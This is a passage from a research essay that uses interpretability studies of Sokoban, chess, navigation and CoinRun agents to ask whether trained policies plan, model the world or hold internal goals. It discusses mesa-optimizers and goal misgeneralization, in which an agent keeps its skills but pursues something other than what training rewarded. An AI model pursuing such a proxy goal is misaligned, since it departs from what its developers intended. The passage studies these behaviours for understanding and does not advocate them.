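The opposing view is that training mostly builds heuristics, each tied to the circumstances where it earned reward. This fits Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever computation produced an action. Hubinger and colleagues observe that engineers usually use far more computing to train a model than to run it. This also supports the view, because it makes sense to do the work in advance and leave a network of "highly-tuned heuristics". Those who hold it can also cite Chapman's point that the world is full of regularities, and that many problems that seem to need search turn out to need a good routine.

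A collection of heuristics can cover many situations and still have no way to detect one it doesn't cover. Chapman admitted this weakness in his own program, Pengi, which could not recognize certain kinds of novel situation and did not improve with practice. The blind version of ANYmal that would walk off a cliff on command had the same weakness. Defenders of search think this is why training on a broad enough range of tasks will eventually favor a general procedure. Their opponents can reply that broader training also gives a network more heuristics, and that people also make poor decisions in situations unlike any they have known.

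The two sides describe the ends of a range, from searching to reacting. Someone learning a puzzle game tries moves and takes them back, later starts to recognize solutions at a glance, and returns to trial and error when the levels get harder. AlphaZero similarly combines search with learned judgment. A network could search in one narrow part of its task and react everywhere else.

Language models that write out long reasoning before they answer have changed two of the conditions. Their own text serves as a memory, and they can write more of it when a problem is hard. By Ginsberg's criterion this makes their behavior cognitive, since extra effort can improve the result. Writing out the reasoning also makes search much easier to implement than in a single pass. Still, a model that tries one approach, abandons it and tries another may be following heuristics about what to write next. To count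 as an optimizer, it would have to choose among the approaches by how well they score on an objective it represents, and the text alone does not show that it does.

### Thermostats

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. It brings the room back to 20 degrees from many starting temperatures, including after somebody opens a window. It does not predict or compare what would happen with the heating on and off.

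Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objected that the 2019 definition of an optimizer groups thermostats with bottle caps as non-optimizers. His *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into two kinds. Selection means evaluating many options and keeping a good one, as a planning program does, or as training does with weights. Control means acting on the one real world and correcting the result along the way. Demski illustrates the distinction with examples instead of defining it formally, and notes that the 2019 mesa-optimizer definition also excludes systems much more powerful than thermostats. A heat-seeking missile can steer toward its target by continual correction, and is just as dangerous even though it considers no alternatives.

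Learned walking policies look like controllers, since they recover from a kick through a series of quick corrections. The motor controllers below them work even more like thermostats. The lowest layer of Brooks's robot Allen also used control to avoid obstacles.

However, a policy could contain an explicit goal without doing any search. A thermostat does no search, yet the setting on its dial meets the definition of an explicit goal, as does the T1's velocity command. Showing that a trained robot never compares options would therefore support Brooks's claim about planning, but it would not test his claim about goals.

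Controllers and planners differ most when the world stops working in the usual way. Suppose an electrician mistakenly connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room keeps getting colder. A planner that predicted the effect of each setting and corrected its predictions when they failed would soon leave the air conditioner off. But a planner whose predictions were as fixed as the thermostat's rule would do no better than the thermostat, so a policy that fails such a test may still have search inside it.

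Researchers therefore have to estimate how often training produces internal search largely by examining networks directly. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that this would be hard, because researchers understood little about how neural networks work inside and had no precise and general definition of an optimizer. Researchers have since found signs of lookahead in some networks trained on chess and Sokoban. They picked those games because planning helps so much in them, so even many such findings would be weak evidence of how common search is among the networks that make robots walk.

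## Do networks trained without a planner learn to plan?

The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Researchers watched how one family of Sokoban networks played, then read and edited the networks' internal activity, and finally traced much of the calculation through the weights. Chess is a second case, although the chess networks learned from programs that use search.

### A network with a memory shaped like the board

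In the version researchers use, a player moves around an 8-by-8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets within 120 steps. Software generates the levels, so the test layouts are different from those used in training. The reward is 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target and −1 for taking one off, with a small penalty for every step.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network, which carries internal activity over from one step to the next. Every square of the board has its own place in the network's memory, and an update to one square draws mostly on that square and its neighbors. The network has three layers and runs all of them three times before each step:

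$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the memory after step $t$, $i_t$ is the encoded image of the board, and each use of $f$ is called a tick. The program contains no puzzle simulator and no procedure for comparing moves. Training was model-free and used only the reward.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 percent of test levels, while a network designed to simulate future moves solved 84 percent. Guez and colleagues looked for planning in behavior alone. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from limited data, and play better with more time, and their network did all three. When they raised the number of boxes from four to seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5 percent. When they made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start, the network solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels.

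The benefit from waiting suggests search but doesn't prove it, because this network passes information mainly between neighboring squares, and even a reactive calculation could need several ticks before a wall on one side of the board affected a box on the other. Success on new layouts doesn't prove planning either, since Chapman's block-stacking program handled a vast number of arrangements without planning. Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behavior, and questioned whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. But the difference between planning and imitating a planner matters for a test of Brooks's approach.

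### Three conditions for planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning, all about what happens inside the network. The network has to form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions. It has to evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans have to influence what it does. These conditions don't require a separate model of the world.

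They guessed that a network with a board-shaped memory would store its plan square by square. For each square, they defined two quantities, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each is up, down, left or right, or "never" if that won't happen again. The correct values depend on the player's later moves, so nobody can fill them in until the level is over.

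Linear probes predicted both quantities from the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square. They did far better than probes that received the board itself, so they weren't just solving the puzzle themselves. Adding the numbers for the eight surrounding squares barely helped, which means that the network keeps the information about a square at that square. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

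They then made the player wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions matched the player's later behavior better over those ticks, so the plan was improving while nothing on the board changed. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the time these representations formed.

The evidence for evaluation is weaker than the evidence for plans, because it consists of examples. In one, the arrows first showed an attractive but impassable route for a box, then a longer route. In another, the network changed which box it assigned to which target. These look like rejected plans, but pictures of a plan changing can't show what caused the change.

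### Editing the plan

To find out whether the network uses these representations, Bush and colleagues changed them. A probe gives each direction a score by multiplying the 32 numbers $g_{x,y}$ at a square by 32 learned weights $w$ and adding up the results. The weights for "up" can therefore also be used to write "up" into the network's memory:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_{\text{up}}$$

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, either for walking to the boxes or for pushing the last box to its target. The network normally took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" into squares along the short route and a single direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the player solved the level by the long route, so the network had to find the rest of that route itself. There were 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting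 25 designs. The table gives the success rates, with random vectors of similar size as a control.

| Layer edited | Player's route: probe vectors | Player's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results for the player's route varied greatly between vectors. Perhaps any large disturbance along the short route can make the network avoid it. But the random vectors still did much worse, especially in the third layer, and after a successful edit the arrows also showed a new route. The network was therefore following a changed plan, which is hard to explain if the arrows were only a by-product of its decisions.

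These levels were built to have a second good route, however, and edits work less reliably on ordinary levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and edited it on difficult standard levels. Edits to a box's direction worked 49.3 percent of the time, or 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. Edits to the player's direction worked only 7.1 percent of the time, or 20.7 percent by the looser measure.

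The figures for the player are low partly because a box's path determines most of what the player has to do, so changing the player's direction while it is pushing a box contradicts the rest of the plan. The network also resisted edits that would have pushed a box against a wall that it later had to leave. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

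### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues also measured how far ahead the plan extends. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps in advance with over 90 percent accuracy. A purely reactive policy would not need to store moves that far ahead.

The researchers noticed that the player sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, although every step reduces the reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and the stored plan improved faster during them (by 0.96 points per step on the probe's accuracy score, compared with 0.60 at other times). Making the player wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving, it often stood still instead. The network had apparently learned to circle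 because circling gave it more ticks before an irreversible push.

Extra time helped the network most on levels where the obvious first move is wrong. On levels it solved only by waiting, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. Because extra effort improves its play, the network's behavior is cognitive by Ginsberg's criterion.

### Chains that grow from both ends

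The order in which the arrows appear shows how the network builds a plan. Short chains of arrows form beside the boxes and the targets. The chains at the boxes grow forward and those at the targets grow backward until they meet. The network extends chains for several boxes at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search.

Searching from both ends can save a lot of work. If each step has three choices and the solution takes ten steps, a forward search may have to examine $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences. Two five-step searches, one from each end, examine $2 \times 3^5 = 486$. The Sokoban network spreads activity across squares instead of listing sequences, but growing a path from both ends should still complete it in fewer ticks.

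Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, followed this description with a study of the network's weights and found that the plan could be read without a probe. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each a grid with one number per square, and 59 of these, the path channels, hold planned movements. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares of its path and a "right" channel at the next two. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the difference wasn't only because there are more path channels.

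The weights build the plan roughly as follows:

1. Weights that respond to the image switch on a few squares next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Other weights extend each chain. In a "right" channel, for example, they copy activity one square to the right when working forward from a box and one square to the left when working backward from a target. Weaker connections pass activity between channels to make a turn, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it.
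3. Walls and other obstacles add negative activity. The same weights that extend a chain carry this negative activity back along it and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another route.
4. Channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so a slightly stronger route soon eliminates its rival.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes, one down and then right, the other right and then down. The network settled on the first within a couple of steps, but when they removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. Guided by their account of the mechanism, they also multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on small boards, solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

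### Whether this counts as search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They had not found a stored value for any plan, and the benefit from waiting didn't track how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine on the same level. In 2025, after tracing the weights, the team claimed to have found a mesa-optimizer, the kind of internal searcher Hubinger and colleagues described.

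The new evidence supports much of that claim. The network holds competing routes, rejects some because they run into obstacles, and keeps the most active one. The activity that marks a route also works somewhat like a score, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But it doesn't reflect the route's length, even though the reward penalizes every step. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one finishes connecting first, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer one.

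Whether this kind of race counts as comparing predicted results depends partly on definitions. The network predicts where a box would go and uses those predictions to discard routes before the player moves. That seems enough to call it planning, though a strict reader could object that it never evaluates complete plans. Whether it is an optimizer depends more on how explicit the objective and the comparison have to be.

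### Chess networks that look ahead

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to play chess without a search program like AlphaZero's. It learned from position evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the transformer reached grandmaster-level strength.

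Amortized planning means doing the heavy computation beforehand, much as Schoppers proposed for robots. We can't tell from the strength of the network's play whether it learned a large set of heuristics or a way of looking ahead.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, with the engine's search switched off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate.

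The network represents each square separately, so the researchers could replace the activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this at the square where the third move would land (the rook's square in the example) typically reduced the probability of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50 to 13 percent. For the most influential of the unrelated squares, the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 percent. A probe identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

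They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Cutting it changes only one number out of about 1.5 million, but in more than a tenth of the puzzles this reduced the probability of the correct move from 50 percent to 18 percent or lower. This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines, and they chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead.

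*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) made the missing comparison, using 609 puzzles that had an alternative line. Disrupting the squares for one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to recover. The mechanism varied a great deal between types of puzzle. The connection Jenner and colleagues found matters much more when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved than it does in other puzzles.

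A network can contain a working look-ahead procedure and still act on a habit that overrides it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the Leela network favored the correct move but the final output did not. Signs of look-ahead remained, and a probe could recover the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, but late layers shifted toward safer play. In 87.3 percent of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers pushed its activity away from caution, it solved 71.7 percent of them.

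Both chess networks can play without a planner, but they were trained on a planner's output. The Leela network learned to predict which moves a search program had examined most, and Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from the evaluations of an engine that searches. The Sokoban network was trained only with a reward, so it is the better example of planning that arose without a planner.

### How far the evidence reaches

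Nobody programmed the Sokoban network to plan, but its designers gave it a memory that suits the puzzle unusually well. Every square of the board has a matching place in memory, and the connections between neighbors correspond to the player's moves. Guez and colleagues found that a network with a flat memory solved only 74 percent of levels, and that a flat-memory version did not improve with extra time. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Guez and colleagues had similar doubts about environments of real-world complexity.

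Even in Sokoban the learned method has limits. Taufeeque and colleagues gave an adapted network simple but long zigzag corridors on larger boards. It solved those up to 15 squares across and failed at 16, however long it waited.

Probes can also be misleading. The 2025 analysis found that the earlier probes had relied partly on channels that merely correlated with the plan. When the path channels were edited directly, the success rate for the player's movements rose from 20.7 to 53.2 percent. For boxes it rose from 82.5 to 86.3 percent, which is within the margin of error. With only the probe for the player's movements, researchers might have concluded that the network hardly used that part of its plan.

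### What this means for Brooks

The Sokoban results count most clearly against Brooks's doubt, in *Intelligence without Representation*, that representations would arise in a network on their own. Training with a reward produced representations in this network, and changing them changes where the boxes go. The results also count against his strong claim about all of intelligence, because training on a task that requires foresight produced a planner.

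Finding planning in Sokoban does not refute Brooks's modest claim. Mistakes in Sokoban can become visible only much later, so it is the kind of task on which Clark expected to find internal representations. We can infer little from it about avoiding obstacles or staying upright.

Brooks's 1991 position is harder to judge. By then he allowed plans as long as they were not central, symbolic or manipulable. The Sokoban network's plan contains no symbols and is spread over a grid of simple units, much like the map in his robot Toto. But other parts of the network extend the plan, erase sections of it and choose between alternatives, so it is hard to call the plan unmanipulable. Brooks could accept this network only by broadening the exemption he made for robots like Toto.

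None of these experiments examined a robot's walking policy. Lee and colleagues' work on ANYmal is closer, but their decoder recovered the robot's present surroundings, not its future steps. In a comparable test, researchers would look for planned footfalls inside a walking network, change one, and check whether the robot took a different but sensible series of steps. Using a probe to predict footfalls from the network's internal state would be weak evidence of planning on its own, because in a steady trot the current phase of the gait determines which foot comes down next. The probe would have to predict better than one given only the robot's sensor readings, ideally on ground such as stepping stones, where a good step depends on where the next one can go.

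## Do trained policies build a model of the world?

The Sokoban network stores moves it is going to make. A policy might also store information about its surroundings, whether or not it uses that information to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that researchers use "world model" for many things, and that even an ordinary policy can be viewed as containing one implicitly. A map, which records where things are, differs from a predictive model, which gives the likely result of each action. Brooks rejected central, manipulable models but accepted partial ones that serve a particular task, so finding a model in a trained policy would not necessarily count against him.

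### Toto's map of landmarks

Matarić's robot Toto shows what sort of model Brooks could accept. It had a ring of twelve sonar sensors, a compass and three buttons. According to *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (1990), its lowest layer used reflex-like rules to trace the edges of rooms and furniture. A second layer picked out landmarks, such as a wall on the left at a particular compass heading, and a third built a map.

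The map was a network of small, identical groups of finite state machines. When Toto detected a new landmark, an unused group assigned itself to that landmark and linked to the groups for neighboring ones. The groups also sent each other predictions about which landmark would come next, and compared these with the landmark detector's output to track the robot's position.

To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed buttons that activated the node for the destination. The activation spread along the links, adding up distance. If it reached the node for the robot's current landmark from the north after 9 meters and from the east after 14, that node would direct the robot north. The node for each landmark along the way set the next direction in the same manner, so the robot followed the shortest route even though no part of the program listed the whole route. *Integration of Representation Into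 Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* describes over 40 trials in a cluttered office across two months.

Brooks stressed that no central process built, maintained or used this map, and that the elements that stored it also did the computing. But Toto compared routes by length before moving, so by the definition used here it planned, and an activated node was an explicit goal.

Toto could not represent a place it had never visited. *Imagination and Situated Cognition* (Stein, 1991) describes MetaToto, a version without this limit. Stein gave the robot a photographed floor plan, and software generated the sonar and compass readings that the robot would get at each point on the plan. Toto's existing layers explored these imagined surroundings and built the usual map, after which the robot could drive to places it had never visited. Stein admitted that this was a step toward classical world models,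 although MetaToto generated readings only for its current imagined position.

### Finding a way through unseen houses

Matarić designed Toto's map by hand. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training with a reward could produce a map that nobody designed. The simulated agent moved through virtual copies of real houses toward a target, such as a point 5 meters north and 2 meters west of its start. At each step it could move forward 25 centimeters, turn 10 degrees or stop. It received the target's coordinates and its own position and heading, but it had no camera and no sense of touch. It earned rewards for getting closer to the target and for reaching it.

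The network carried a general-purpose memory from step to step. Unlike the Sokoban network's board-shaped memory, this memory had nothing in its layout that corresponded to a floor plan.

In houses not used in training, the agent reached the target 95.1 percent of the time. Its path efficiency, which compares each path with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9 percent. A hand-written program that heads for the target and follows any wall it hits scored 46 percent on this measure, even when the researchers supplied the direction to turn at each wall. The trained agent also followed walls, without being rewarded for it. A linear probe predicted from the agent's memory whether the last move had caused a collision, with 98 percent accuracy. The agent had no collision sensor, but it could detect a collision by moving less than expected.

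Wijmans and colleagues measured how far back the agent's memory mattered by rebuilding it from only the most recent observations. With a single observation, the agent almost never reached its target. Its performance improved as the memory covered more steps, up to about a thousand, in which the agent typically traveled 89 meters.

They then trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of a trip. On average, the drawn and true plans overlapped in 32.5 percent of the area they covered together, compared with 12.5 percent when the memory came from an untrained network that had followed the same paths. If the agent had followed one wall of a corridor, the drawing often included the opposite wall. But the drawing network had also learned what houses usually look like, so its drawings may be clearer than the agent's own map. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge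 that the memory alone could not have supplied the unvisited parts.

In a second experiment, which depended less on a drawing, the researchers copied the memory from the end of a trip into another blind agent, trained to use such memories, and had it make the same trip. Its path efficiency was 85.0 percent. It left out the first agent's detours, mostly did not follow walls, and took shortcuts through places the first agent had never been. It did equally well on the return trip, which would be hard to explain if the memory were just a list of turns.

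The copied memory accounts for about 13 of the 22 points by which the second agent outscored the first, since second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 13 points lower. The rest presumably came from the second agent's own training or some other difference in the setup.

### Partial contents, central storage

Brooks could accept what this map contains, because it is partial and depends on the task. Wijmans and colleagues recovered the agent's past positions from its memory less accurately when those positions were on detours that looped back on themselves. The memory retained little about the parts of the trip that did not help the agent reach its target.

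Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a map in the memories of agents with a depth camera. They suspect that training produces maps only when no easier solution is available. Brooks could have explained this by saying that an agent that can see the room has less need to remember it, but nobody tested whether this was why the maps were missing.

The blind agent's memory is stored less like Toto's. The agent keeps everything it remembers in one set of about 3,000 numbers, which the whole network reads and updates at each step. The researchers could copy these numbers into another network and use them for a different trip, like a data file. Toto's map, by contrast, was part of the machinery that computed the route. However, the engineers chose the single shared memory and training determined what went into it, so the central storage isn't evidence of what training favors.

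The copying experiment shows that a second agent could use the memory as a map, while the memory limits show that the first agent needed its past observations. Neither directly tests whether the first agent used the map to navigate. Other studies test this more directly by interfering with an agent's network. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained an agent in simulated mazes with only occasional rewards. Its ability to navigate fell sharply when they disturbed the parts of its internal activity that carried the most information about its movements. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, earlier found that switching off critical individual neurons could also change an agent's behavior dramatically.

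Damage of this kind shows that a network needs certain activity, but not that the activity serves as a map, because an agent could get lost for many reasons. A better test would be to add an imaginary wall to the agent's map and check whether the agent walks around it. The terrain that researchers decoded from ANYmal's memory has not been tested this way either.

### A theorem about general agents

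Experiments on particular networks can't establish whether every capable agent needs a model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) tried to prove that a large class of capable agents must have one. They begin with Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model, and grant that agents trained without explicit models have largely supported his view. They then ask whether such agents have avoided learning a model or learned one implicitly.

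The theorem concerns predictive models. It assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can observe the current state and can get from any state to any other. An action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and a world model is an estimate of these probabilities. The agent receives a goal as an input and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, $n$, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

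The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent, so with $\delta = 0.5$ it has to succeed at least half as often. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can estimate each probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

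The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. The theorem holds for any training method and any kind of network.

### Ten pushes on a door

The proof gives the agent goals that force it to bet on what will happen. Suppose a push opens a stiff door with probability 0.7, and the door closes again after each attempt. A robot succeeds if it turns left first and then gets at most $k$ openings in ten pushes, or if it turns right first and then gets more than $k$. The robot can't control how many pushes work, so its first turn reveals which outcome it is betting on.

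| $k$ | Turn left: at most $k$ openings | Turn right: more than $k$ openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | Right |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | Right |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | Left |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | Left |

The investigator asks about each value of $k$ in turn. A perfect agent switches from right to left at $k = 7$, and dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7. The robot never has to touch the door, because the investigator only needs to know how it would respond to each goal. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

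An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ can sometimes choose the less likely option, provided that its chance of success is at least half that of the other. It could therefore turn left already at 6, or keep turning right until 8, which gives an estimate anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Each push involves two subgoals and the first turn adds one more, so the goal has a depth of 21. The theorem allows an error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{20 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.20$$

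With 1,000 pushes instead of ten, the limit falls to about 0.02. An agent can therefore fail much more often than necessary and still reveal accurate probabilities, as long as it meets the same standard on very long goals. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be large compared with a very small probability.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. After 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 for goals built from 10 repetitions and 0.034 for goals built from 50. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents had already learned an explicit model from experience and used it to plan. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices,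 but not that model-free training produces one.

### Looking only one step ahead

The theorem does not apply to agents that choose actions only for their immediate result. Suppose a robot has to open the door in a single action, by pushing or kicking. It should push if pushing works 70 percent of the time and kicking 60 percent, and also if the figures are 20 and 10 percent, so its choice shows which action works more often but not how often either one works. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind put no bound on any of the probabilities.

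Neither the main theorem nor this exception covers agents that pursue one distant goal at a time. The theorem applies to goals with at least two subgoals, and the exception covers only immediate results. The blind navigator was one of these agents, because it had to reach a single destination eventually. The theorem also requires that an agent can observe its whole surroundings, which the navigator couldn't do. Its map is therefore evidence that a model can arise even where the theorem doesn't imply one.

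Other researchers have since relaxed the requirement of full observation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete information and to agents that act partly at random. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* also covers incomplete information, but assumes that the agent's situation can be reset and the questioning repeated. This is easy in a simulator. With a physical robot, resets would be approximate at best, but the result still holds in that case.

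### Whether anything uses the model

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not use the model that an outsider can extract from its policy. Their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains.

An agent that looked up the right action for every goal and situation in an enormous table would also meet the theorem's conditions. An investigator could recover the door's probability from ten of the table's entries, although no single entry contains it and the agent never calculates it. A real network is too small to store such a table, so it probably generates its actions in a more compact way. It could use a predictive model, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

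In Brooks's view, representations exist in the eye of an observer. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives that view a mathematical form. It proves that if an agent can perform a regulation task, meaning that it keeps something under control, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses. On this account, the observer imposes the model from outside, and it may be trivial. A thermostat could qualify without containing anything that most people would call a model.

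Richens and colleagues have a good reply to the suggestion that they are only interpreting behavior. Their method recovers the true probabilities in the agent's world, whereas one can invent beliefs and preferences that make even a purely random agent appear rational without learning anything about its world. An agent that ignored how often the door opens would turn the wrong way for some values of $k$ and fail to meet the standard.

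The theorem therefore seriously challenges Brooks's strong claim about all of intelligence, although it doesn't specify the mechanism. A robot can usually try something and sense what happens, but the door goals require it to commit before the first push. To choose well across many such goals, its policy must already contain information about the door. Brooks could reply that this information need not form a central or manipulable model, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

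The theorem supports much weaker conclusions about walking robots. The T1 humanoid's policy accepts a commanded velocity, so nobody can instruct it to choose between two sequences of subgoals. Following a velocity command while staying upright also covers a far narrower range of goals than the theorem requires. A walking policy might still predict how the ground will respond to a foot, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it does.

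## Can a goal be found inside a trained policy?

A policy can have a goal without planning or keeping a map, as a thermostat does. Watching where the policy goes may not be enough to identify that goal, because whatever earned reward in training may always have appeared with something else, such as a particular place or color. Researchers have to separate the two before they can tell which one the policy responds to.

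### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a video game named CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past moving and stationary obstacles to a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. The level ends when the character collects it or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 steps.

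Langosco and colleagues trained a network with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The network had no memory and chose each move based on a single image. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning a policy keeps its skills in new situations but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

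The number of coins the agent collects is a poor guide to what it pursues, because many coins lie in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels with their own scoring method, and the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A program that ignored the screen and switched randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a proprietary remedy, but this comparison doesn't depend on it. They think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly comes from avoiding hazards. On one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

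Varying the coin's position in training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels helped greatly, and more variety helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level also went for coins elsewhere.

This is domain randomization applied to the goal instead of the physics, and it isn't always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that policies trained with ordinary domain randomization still misgeneralized in simple grid worlds. Selecting training levels by regret, the gap between the policy's score and the best possible score, worked better. A policy that always runs to the right has high regret on levels where the coin is not at the end, so this method can concentrate on those levels even if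 they are rare.

### Running right without a goal

The reward function in CoinRun rewarded exactly what the designers wanted, which was collecting the coin. But a reward for reaching the end of the level would have produced the same scores on every training level, so nothing in training could favor the coin over the end. The experiment shows that a reward function does not determine what a policy pursues, as Turner had argued on other grounds.

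The agent's behavior does not show that it has an internal goal, because a reflex to press "right" and jump at obstacles would produce much the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not demonstrate an internal optimizer, and one of their experiments makes the reflex explanation more plausible. They let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

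The policy had learned to move in a direction, but the critic that guided its training gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. In a test on 950 images, the critic's estimates were about the same whether or not a coin was visible.

The team's maze experiments are harder to explain as a habit of moving in one direction. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. These agents had to detect an object and find a way to it, so their networks probably contain some information about where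 the object is.

### A mouse with two destinations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for such information in another of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which was trained to steer a mouse to cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights and no memory, and it chooses each move from an image of the whole maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right.

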